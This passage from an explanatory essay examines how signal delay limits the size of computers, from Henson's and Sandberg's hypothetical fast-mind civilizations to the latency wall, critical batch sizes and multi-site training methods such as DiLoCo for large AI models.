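Other writers expect advanced minds to avoid these delays by staying compact. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) quotes a version of this argument by the physicist Frank Wilczek. At a clock rate of 10 gigahertz, light travels just over an inch between computational steps. Wilczek infers that thinkers who need to exchange up-to-date information cannot be much farther apart than that, and that the most advanced ones would keep their technology small to be quick and coherent.

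An inch is the right limit only if the thinkers need new information from each other at every tick. If they need it once every thousand ticks, the limit is 30 metres. The argument also applies only to the hardware that does the thinking, so a compact brain can have a large body, as one reader of the article replied.

The LessWrong essay on fast minds extends the argument from single minds to civilizations. It argues that the faster minds run, the more remote distant places seem to them, so a civilization of fast minds would keep building denser hardware at home rather than expand into space. To a mind running a billion times faster than a human mind, a trip to the nearest star at the speed of light would seem to take over four billion years.

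This step is much weaker than the case for compact minds. A machine can wait, and Bradbury noted that it could suspend itself and use energy only to repair damage. The conclusion also requires nearly everyone to stay at home. Another reader of the Wilczek article objected that a civilization has no single set of priorities, and that a single member who wanted the energy of other stars could start the spread through the galaxy.

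### Henson's 300-metre community

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Keith Henson, a long-time advocate of space settlement, considers people who have transferred their minds to computers and run them a million times faster. He expects competition to push people towards such speeds because faster thinkers have an advantage. He cites stock trading, where firms were moving their computers closer to the exchanges because a lag of five microseconds, the delay over about one kilometre of optical fibre, could lose them the trade.

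A telephone conversation becomes awkward if replies take more than about two seconds. For minds running a million times faster than ours, two subjective seconds last two microseconds, in which light travels 300 metres and back. Henson therefore puts the community on a sphere 300 metres in diameter, with a surface of about 283,000 square metres. If each mind's computer is a ten-centimetre cube, 100 of them fit on a square metre, which gives a population of about 28 million. Each mind would use 20 kilowatts, so the sphere would sit in the deep ocean for cooling.

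Signal delay limits the diameter, but the population is limited mostly by heat. Henson arranges the cubes in one layer so that water can cool them all. If they could fill the whole sphere, 14 billion would fit within the same conversational range. If the signals travelled through fibre instead of at the full speed of light, the diameter would shrink to about 200 metres and the single layer would hold about 13 million minds.

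Henson calculates that every tenfold increase in speed cuts the population by a factor of 100, so a community running 100 million times faster than humans would have only 2,800 members. Henson assumes that a brain works at about 200 cycles per second. If it ran 100 million times faster, each cycle would last 0.05 nanoseconds, in which light travels 1.5 centimetres. A ten-centimetre mind would then have a latency ratio of nearly 7, so it would have to shrink or become more modular.

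The article also lists subjective delays for longer distances at a millionfold speed, and three of the four are wrong:

| Round trip | Henson's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| To the other side of the Earth | 3 days | 1.5 days |
| To the Moon | 2 months | 1 month |
| To the far side of the Earth's orbit | 2,169 years | 63 years |
| To a spacecraft 10 light-years away | 20 million years | 20 million years |

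The third correction matters most. The far side of the Earth's orbit is 2 AU away, so a reply takes 33 minutes of real time, or 63 years at a million-fold speedup. Henson used the figure of over 2,000 years to argue that a community spread around a star could not remain a single polity. Sixty-three years is still far longer than the three years Magellan's expedition spent out of touch, Henson's own example of a serious delay. But it is within a human lifetime, and people who had transferred their minds to computers might live much longer.

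The result also depends on using a telephone call as the standard. If the community could tolerate Magellan's three years, its members could be up to 14 million kilometres apart, 37 times the distance to the Moon. The 300-metre sphere is a good estimate of how far apart very fast people could chat, but it does not limit how far apart they could trade, share a legal system or work on the same science.

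In a mailing-list post, Henson (2026) suggests that an unusual dimming of Tabby's star might have been the shadow of a structure with about 409 times the surface area of the Earth, apparently optimized for computation at 65 K. Astronomers generally attribute the star's dimming to dust. If the structure existed and were square, light would take about 1.5 seconds to cross it, or more than two weeks of subjective time for minds running a million times faster than humans. Its builders would presumably have cared more about efficient computation than about fast communication across the structure.

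### Sandberg's hierarchy

In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg answers the claim that very fast civilizations would lose interest in a world that seemed frozen to them. The upper levels of a large hierarchy can run arbitrarily slowly, so the civilization as a whole might find the universe's pace convenient even though the universe seemed frozen to its individual members.

On a planet covered with Henson's sped-up people, who live a million times faster than normal, a message that took 0.04 seconds to reach the other side would seem to take 11 hours. Neighbours could still talk normally. In outside time, the planet could collect news from everywhere 25 times a second, or issue a decision based on replies from everywhere about 12 times a second. As a whole, it could respond to events at least as quickly as a person can.

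Henson's limit on conversation still holds in this example, so the two sides disagree less about physics than about the purpose of a large system. Henson and Wilczek value speed and up-to-date contact between everyone involved, which both require short distances. Dust clouds and Matrioshka brains are meant to get the most computation from a star, and distance matters for that only if the parts depend on one another.

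A hierarchy gives up shared awareness, because its upper levels receive summaries that are out of date when they arrive. On the sped-up planet, a report from the far side is 11 subjective hours old. In the parsec-sized swarm, a report is 6.5 years old in real time and 6.5 million years old for members running at a millionfold speed. Both are hierarchies in Sandberg's sense, but the planet's upper level could plausibly keep track of what its members were doing, while the swarm's could know only what they did long ago. Shainline's asteroid belt, with delays of several seconds, falls between them. Whether the upper level of any such system counts as a mind depends on the theory of consciousness.

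Sandberg's reply therefore refutes the claim that fast minds make large civilizations impossible, but it does not show that one mind can be both large and fast. A compact group would beat the hierarchy wherever the first response wins, as in Henson's trading example, while the hierarchy would have the advantage in a contest that depended on total resources and lasted long enough.

A designer who wants speed as well as power could separate the thinking from the energy supply. Curtis and colleagues mention concentrated nodes that would do fast serial calculation using energy beamed from the rest of a swarm. The swarm could be light-years across, while the node would have to be small enough for signals to cross it within a cycle. This could work because the node can use energy already on its way without waiting for a reply from the swarm. However, the node could use only as much power as its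 cooling system could remove as heat.

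## Training one model inside one data centre

Star-sized computers are hypothetical, but in the machines that companies use to train AI models, some parts already have to wait for others. Training a large language model occupies tens of thousands of chips or more for months. Most of them are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many multiplications at once. Some of these chips exchange results every millisecond or so and others only every few seconds, so how long a cable can be depends on how often the chips it connects exchange results.

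### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of text, usually several million tokens. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent a token by large tables of parameters, called matrices, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer predicts the next token at every position in the text. The software compares these predictions with the real text and calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong they were.

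The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order and calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the layer's own parameters and one for the gradient passed to the layer below. In total, a step takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token.

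Then chips that processed different parts of the batch add up their gradients, and an algorithm called the optimizer uses the total to adjust every parameter slightly. The next step uses the adjusted parameters, so it cannot start until the adjustment is finished.

A training run therefore goes through its steps in order, and through the model's layers in order within each step. These two sequences are the serial part of the job in Amdahl's law, which cannot be divided among any number of chips, although engineers can divide nearly everything else.

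### Four ways to divide the work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four methods and argue that no others exist for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work:

| Method | What each chip handles | What the chips send | How often | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch | Gradients | Once per step | The update of the parameters |
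| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each matrix | Partial results | After every one or two matrix multiplications | The next multiplication |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Results for each token | Wherever the next layer is on another chip | The chips with the next layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Results for each token | In every layer | The next layer |

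In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups communicate only to combine their gradients, using a collective operation called an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients and gives every group the total.

Tensor parallelism needs the same operation far more often. Suppose a layer must multiply 12,000 pairs of numbers and add up the products, and eight chips share the job. Each chip handles 1,500 pairs and gets a partial sum, but none can use the total until the group has added all eight partial sums. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the paper from a research organization that tracks AI trends, explains that developers therefore use tensor parallelism only over very fast connections, such as Nvidia's NVLink, which at the time typically joined eight GPUs in one server.

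A pipeline sends less data but can leave chips idle. If eight groups of chips each hold an eighth of the layers and the whole batch moves through together, only one group works at a time. Engineers split the batch into smaller microbatches so that the groups can work on different ones at once. With P groups and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

which is 88 per cent for eight groups and a single microbatch but 18 per cent for 32 microbatches. A newer schedule eliminates the idle time by postponing the calculation of the parameters' own gradients, which no other layer is waiting for. It needs at least 15 microbatches for eight groups.

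Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to one or a few experts in each layer. All the tokens in a microbatch have to wait until the slowest one is delivered.

Large training runs combine several methods of parallelism because the number of GPUs they can use is the product of the splits from each method. Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, was trained on 4,096 GPUs as 64 copies of the model, each divided into eight pipeline stages, with each stage split across eight GPUs by tensor parallelism. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that one of its matrix multiplications took about a millisecond on each chip. Light travels 200 kilometres through fibre in that time, but the chips that had to combine the results were in the same server.

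### The critical batch size

A batch is a sample of the training text, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the best direction to move the parameters. A larger batch gives a better estimate, so the run needs fewer steps. Since chips can process the tokens of a batch simultaneously, larger batches turn serial work into parallel work. But once the estimate is precise enough, making the batch larger barely reduces the number of steps.

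Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe this with a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B_crit/B)

Here B is the batch size, B_crit is the critical batch size, and the maximum is the progress per step with an infinitely large batch. Far below the critical size, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. At the critical size, each step makes half the maximum progress, so even an infinite batch would at most halve the number of steps. Compared with training at the critical size, a batch ten times larger would cut the number of steps by 45 per cent and use 5.5 times as much data.

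The critical size grows as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and take more text to detect. How fast it grows largely determines how much training runs can grow before they reach the latency limit.

### The latency floor

However many chips take part, a training run lasts at least as long as its steps take in sequence, and each step lasts at least as long as one trip through all the layers and back. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each layer has two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass that other layers must wait for. If L is the number of layers and τ is the shortest possible time for one multiplication and the exchange that follows it, then

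training time ≥ number of steps × 4Lτ

The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. For the number of tokens, they use the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that a given amount of computation produces the best model with about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters then needs 20N/B steps, so the largest model that developers can train in a time t has

N = Bt / (80Lτ)

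At six FLOPs per parameter per token, training it takes 120N² FLOPs.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, a τ of 9 microseconds and three months of training. Each step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit into the three months. This allows a model of about 440 trillion parameters and a training run of 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP. They call this limit the latency wall.

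Models of recent sizes are far below this limit. By the same rules, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 2 million steps, so each can last four seconds, more than a thousand times the 3.6-millisecond minimum. Larger models need more steps, which leaves less time for each, until at the limit the time available for a step equals the minimum.

### Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's forecast

Efficiency would fall long before a run reached the wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that finds the fastest way to divide a three-month run among GPUs. With Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, efficiency drops below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This figure is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

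The main cause of this drop is bandwidth. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows and columns takes d³ multiplications but requires moving only about 3d² numbers. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data by only a factor of four. Larger training runs need more chips to finish on time, so each chip gets a smaller piece of each multiplication. Eventually, moving the numbers takes longer than multiplying them. The older A100 chip reaches this point at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a slightly larger training run than for the H100, because Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than its bandwidth.

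When bandwidth limits a training run, a developer can still get more work done by paying for more chips. If efficiency falls with the cube root of the number of chips, as it may when a run combines three of the methods, ten times as many chips do 4.6 times as much work. Once the run reaches the latency wall, adding chips no longer increases the amount of work done.

The forecast also covers improved hardware:

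| Hardware | Run size at which efficiency falls |
|---|---|
| H100s with 2024 connections | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All latencies ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink bandwidth between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Both, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Shortening the delays or increasing the bandwidth alone gives a factor of 5 to 20, because whichever is left unchanged still limits the run. Doing both gives a factor of 2,500.

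Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their formulas to be right only to within one or two powers of ten. The simulation is optimistic because it leaves out chip failures and some of the model's operations. The wall also depends on the square of several uncertain quantities. For example, developers often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and this implies about 40 tokens per parameter. That ratio would halve the size of run at which the wall appears, because a smaller model trained on more text needs more steps for the same amount of computation.

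The same Epoch study contains another estimate of the wall, between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. It assumes longer delays and deeper models, but its starting batches of 60 million tokens and nine months of training partly offset these. Its agreement with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate is not independent confirmation, because the study uses their measurement of the delay inside a GPU.

### Training runs and clusters in 2026

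In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected that, if growth continued, developers would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the level at which efficiency should start to fall, in about three years and the wall in about seven. According to a summary of Epoch AI's findings from mid-2026, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a fortieth of the first level and less than a forty-thousandth of the wall.

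Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training runs for leading language models have grown fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027 and the wall in early 2032, close to the original forecast. However, about a year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest known run, although at that rate the largest should have been five times as large by then. Developers often keep such figures secret, so a larger run may exist.

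They may also have preferred to use their chips for other things. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, cites an Epoch researcher's estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, so the run would probably have used around half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and serving users.

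Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. As of November 2026, the largest known site by this measure was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The largest by electrical power was a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI warns that a whole data centre is not necessarily used for a single training run.

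If Colossus 2 used all its chips for one training run, and each ran at 40 per cent of its peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it could complete about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. On the same assumptions, Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could complete about 1.2 × 10²⁸. Both runs are below the size at which efficiency should fall.

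A longer training run would use more compute in total, but it would raise the limits even more. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, both limits grow with the square of the training time, because a longer run has time for more steps and each step can train a larger model. A nine-month run would start to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and reach the wall at about 2 × 10³². Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year and would reach about nine months around 2027. Instead of training for longer than that, a developer would usually do better to wait and start with newer chips and algorithms.

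Electrical power and chip production will probably limit the size of training runs before latency does. Epoch's study of the limits up to 2030 identifies these two as the tightest constraints and concludes that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be possible by then. It describes the latency wall as distant.

### Light delay and equipment delay

The latency wall comes from the time that signals need, but very little of that time is spent travelling, so the wall is a weaker example of the size argument than it appears.

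Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 9 microseconds include 4.5 microseconds inside a single GPU. They measured this on an A100 as the shortest time in which standard software could complete a matrix multiplication, however small. Most of it is the overhead of starting and finishing the operation. The other 4.5 microseconds are an allowance for the network. A single message over InfiniBand, a fast network between servers, takes about 1 microsecond, and an all-reduce among the eight GPUs of one server takes about 10. A signal in fibre travels a kilometre in 5 microseconds, so it could cross a one-metre server in 5 nanoseconds. Almost all of the all-reduce's 10 microseconds is therefore spent handling messages.

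Light's travel time is a similarly small share of the delay in larger groups. In an example from Epoch's study, 2,000 GPUs divide each multiplication, and each all-reduce involves some of the GPUs in 16 servers. The all-reduce takes about 50 microseconds, including 40 for communication between servers. With 72 GPUs per cabinet and five square metres of floor per cabinet, 2,000 GPUs would fit into a square 12 metres wide, which light in fibre crosses in 0.06 microseconds.

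The wall is inversely proportional to the square of τ, so it is easy to calculate where it would be if every other delay disappeared. The table keeps Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's other assumptions and counts one crossing per exchange:

| Distance between the chips | Light delay in fibre | Latency wall with light delay alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m (2,000 processors) | 0.06 microseconds | 5 × 10³⁵ FLOP |
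| 83 m (a hall of 100,000 processors) | 0.4 microseconds | 1 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 1 km | 5 microseconds | 7 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 10 km | 50 microseconds | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

If each exchange needed two crossings, the wall would be four times lower in every row.

For chips in one hall, removing the equipment delay would move the wall by a factor of almost 500. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second for 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At that efficiency, a run of 10³⁴ FLOP would use nearly 30 times the world's annual energy consumption. The speed of light is therefore not the limiting factor for training inside a single hall.

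If the chips that share a multiplication were more than 1.8 kilometres apart, light delay would exceed the delay that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. With the chips 10 kilometres apart, light delay alone would put the latency wall about 30 times lower than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do.

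A machine big enough to reach the wall would be several kilometres wide. If each processor performed 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak rate of the chips in a GB200 cabinet, a run of 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months would take at least 1.2 billion processors. At the same floor space per cabinet, these processors would fill a square 9 kilometres wide and use about 2 terawatts, four times the average electricity production of the United States. A signal would need 45 microseconds to cross the site.

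Whether 45 microseconds is too long depends on how often signals must cross the site during each step. Combining the gradients might take two crossings, or 90 microseconds, which is 2.5 per cent of a 3.6-millisecond step. But each step also includes 400 matrix multiplications in sequence. If every one required an exchange across the whole site, the signals would take 18 milliseconds, five times the length allowed for the step. The designers would have to keep the chips that share a multiplication close together and let only the gradients travel far. Because only the gradients have to travel far, developers can also consider training one model in several cities.

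Better equipment would make distance matter more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think the delay per multiplication could fall to perhaps 0.9 microseconds with technology similar to today's, which would raise the latency wall a hundredfold, to about 2 × 10³³ FLOP. Crossing the 83-metre hall would then account for nearly half of that delay. But latency has improved less since 2017 than any other important measure of hardware performance, according to Epoch's summary of the paper.

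Engineers can reduce the delay between servers by putting more GPUs into each server, so that fewer exchanges leave it, or by connecting servers directly instead of through a hierarchy of switches. They can also change the software. For Llama 3.1, Meta modified Nvidia's communication library and reported savings of tens of microseconds.

### Larger batches

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph see more potential in changing how developers train models. In their formula, the wall grows with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, (B/L)². They hold this ratio constant because they expect both numbers to grow at similar rates. In their more detailed model, the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of the training computation, so a run with a million times as much computation can use batches ten times as large.

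Other measurements suggest that the critical batch size grows faster. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that it grows with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47, so ten times as many tokens allow batches about three times as large. With this rule, efficiency drops at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸, according to Epoch's summary. With a still steeper rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it drops at 3 × 10³³. The choice of rule changes the result by a factor of more than 100,000, far more than any of the hardware improvements in the forecast.

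Later research has mostly supported the view that the critical batch size grows with the amount of data. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly at different points during training. It increased as training went on, in a similar pattern for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. When they then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with small batches at first and larger ones later, it reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43 per cent fewer steps. If the largest runs could save as much, the wall would move up about threefold.

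*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a formula in which the number of steps needed at each batch size depends on the amount of training data and very little on the size of the model. This implies that training a model on more data would allow larger batches, but making the model larger would not by itself do so.

The critical batch size may also depend on the optimization method. For 10.4 billion training tokens, the rule of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical size of about 1 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with the same number of training tokens but a different optimization method, in which batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens all led to nearly the same loss. The experiment was small, and researchers use different thresholds to define the critical size, but the result fits Epoch's suggestion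 that other optimizers might allow larger batches.

Researchers already use the rule to plan experiments. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes setting batches at least 20 per cent below the predicted critical size, for runs of up to 152 billion tokens. Applying the rule at the latency wall requires extrapolating much further. If both the batch size and the number of layers follow their measured trends, the wall moves to about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, with batches of 3 billion tokens. Developers would run out of text long before reaching that point, because such a run would need about 300 quadrillion tokens, thousands of times more than any known run has used and 15 times Epoch's highest estimate of what will be available by 2030.

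A developer could have reasons to stay below the critical batch size even when larger batches would save time. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final performance, and cites early research in which models trained with large batches did worse on new data.

### Wider models with fewer layers

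A model can also grow by having wider layers instead of more of them. The extra multiplications can run in parallel, while each extra layer has to wait for the one before it. Halving the number of layers at the same batch size would quadruple the size of training run at which signal delay becomes the limit.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph projected the number of layers from the models in the Chinchilla study, where it grew roughly with the number of parameters to the power of 0.27. On that trend, a model with 440 trillion parameters would have about 800 layers. If developers could keep to 100 layers while batches grew at the slow rate in the detailed model, the wall would move to about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

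Such models would be unusually wide for their depth. A model with 440 trillion parameters in 100 layers would represent each token with about 740,000 numbers, compared with roughly 10,000 in the large language models of 2024. Nobody knows how well a model of that shape would learn. The Chinchilla study did not test whether the depths of its models were the best ones, and Epoch calls the trend weak evidence about future models.

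The evidence that models could work with fewer layers is indirect. Epoch's study of scaling up to 2030 mentions experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the intermediate layers from trained models with only a small loss of performance. But those models were trained with all their layers, so the result does not show that a model trained with half as many would perform as well.

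## Training one model across distant sites

A developer that cannot get enough electricity in one place could put complete copies of a model at several sites, connect them by optical fibre and send only the gradients between them. How well this works depends mainly on how much data the sites exchange and how often.

### Delay and bandwidth between two sites

Suppose two sites 1,000 kilometres apart train a model with a trillion parameters. Each site processes half of every batch, which takes ten seconds, and then sends its gradients to the other. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel between them through fibre, a two-thousandth of the processing time. The gradients contain one two-byte number per parameter, or 16 terabits in total. A link of 10 terabits per second takes 1.6 seconds to carry them.

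Transmission thus takes 320 times as long as travel. The two would be equal only if the cable were 320,000 kilometres long, eight times the Earth's circumference, or the link carried 3,200 terabits per second. Bandwidth therefore limits these sites long before the speed of light does, and a developer can add bandwidth by laying more fibre.

Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the distance between them as 1,000 kilometres. A signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for that length of fibre, yet training ran at over 96 per cent of its single-site efficiency. The software broke the data passing between the sites into chunks and sent them while the chips were still computing, so the chips rarely had to wait.

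### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt network

The same Epoch article describes a much larger case, a ten-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token. Training it would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as much as Grok 4. The run would take 100 days, with 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

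A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of fibre between the sites. With links of 6,000 terabits per second, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5 per cent of a training step. Transmitting the data takes up nearly nine tenths of the exchange. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

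The result depends on batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a size that Epoch extrapolated from smaller experiments. The largest batches used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the imagined run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and each exchange would take about 80 per cent as long as a step. Larger batches reduce the effect of distance because the sites do more work between exchanges.

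Epoch AI's study of scaling up to 2030 estimates the effect of light delay separately. It assumes an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre through the major US data centres and two trips around it per step, which together take 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could then have at most 240 million steps. With batches of 60 million tokens, that allows about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, within the study's range for the latency wall on modern GPU clusters. The bandwidth that Epoch expects to be achievable by 2030 would limit the run further, to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

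### What companies have built

Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. For Gemini 2.5, Google divided each batch among nearby buildings, according to Epoch. Before Google released Gemini 2, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were carrying out plans to train large models across multiple campuses.

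Microsoft has described a network for training across widely separated regions. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected a new site in Atlanta to its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 kilometres away. Transformer quotes the founder of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to link its data centres. These reports show that Microsoft is building the capacity, but not how often a single training run uses it.

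Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run, and to spread training across sites only when they cannot get enough power in one place, probably above ten gigawatts. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Hollow-core fibre and orbital clusters

In hollow-core fibre, light travels through air or another gas instead of glass, at almost its vacuum speed. Microsoft bought Lumenisity, a maker of this fibre, in 2022, and announced in 2024 that it would install 15,000 kilometres of it within two years. Over 1,000 kilometres, hollow-core fibre would cut the delay from 4.9 to about 3.3 milliseconds. That would shorten the 1.6-second exchange between the two sites in the example by about 0.1%.

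The faster fibre matters more for chips that exchange results thousands of times per second. With it, light delay would use up Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 9 microseconds per multiplication at about 2.7 kilometres instead of 1.8.

Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would put AI chips on solar-powered satellites and connect them by laser. Google's example cluster has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, and the company planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Light would cross the cluster in about 7 microseconds, which would hardly affect a training step that lasts seconds. But 7 microseconds is close to all the time allowed for one multiplication, so chips that share a multiplication would probably have to be on the same satellite or neighbouring ones. The satellites have to fly close together mainly for bandwidth, because a laser beam spreads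 as it travels and a distant receiver catches less of its light.

### Training locally and merging

Developers without such fast links can let the sites communicate less often. In 2023, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted an older idea to language models. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and the method works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
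2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the text for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the starting parameters, and every site continues from the result.

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 1.30 and 1.10, the average change is 0.20, so simple averaging would set it to 1.20. The second optimizer also has momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier merges, so a parameter that has been rising may end up higher than 1.20.

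A merge transfers about as much data as an ordinary exchange of gradients, so merging every 500 steps cuts the total traffic by a factor of 500. In the two-site example, a link of 20 gigabits per second could then replace one of 10 terabits per second.

The first experiments were small. Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model across eight sites, merging the sites' copies every 500 steps, and reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Synchronizing at every step with the same amount of computation gave 15.30. A single site reached 14.72 by running eight times as many steps in sequence, but this took eight times as long.

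Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes. The sites merge a few layers at a time instead of the whole model, which spreads out the traffic. They keep training while the data travels, and send each number in 4 bits. For a one-billion-parameter model trained at two sites on 250 billion tokens, these changes reduced the data exchanged by a factor of 400, from 4,418 terabytes to 11. In a simulation with a link of one gigabit per second, the run took 8.75 hours instead of 1,097. The final loss was the same, and the merged model scored slightly higher on two tests of reasoning and about two points lower on a third.

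### The cost of more sites

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how the loss depends on the size of the model and the number of sites. The sites merged every 30 steps. The table compares the final loss with that of ordinary synchronized training, so a positive number means a worse model:

| Parameters | Two sites | Four sites | Eight sites |
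|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Splitting training across sites hurts larger models less, and with two sites the largest ones do slightly better than with synchronized training. This gain does not come from dividing the work, because the method also beat ordinary training at every size when Charles and colleagues used it at a single site, where it adds a momentum step every 30 steps. Compared with that single-site version, the 2.4-billion-parameter model did 1.5 per cent worse with eight sites, and the 10-billion-parameter model did no worse with two sites and 0.5 per cent worse with four.

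The penalty for four sites also stopped shrinking at 2.4 billion parameters. This may be because the researchers set up the larger runs from predictions instead of tuning them extensively, but the result is still a reason for caution about much larger models.

Making up a small difference in loss can take a lot of computation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from these results that training at eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. A naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single site to get the same result.

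### Sites that never wait

In the original method, the sites still wait for the slowest one at each merge. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their system at Google divides the model into 24 fragments. At each step, a central program collects copies of one fragment from the sites that are ready, merges them and sends back the result. Each site keeps training throughout and replaces its own copy when the merged one arrives, usually within two steps.

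The new method is mainly meant to survive hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year, one fails every 26 seconds in a system of 1.2 million chips. In simulations of such a system, conventional training that could drop failed chips and continue did useful work 58 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the new method with eight groups.

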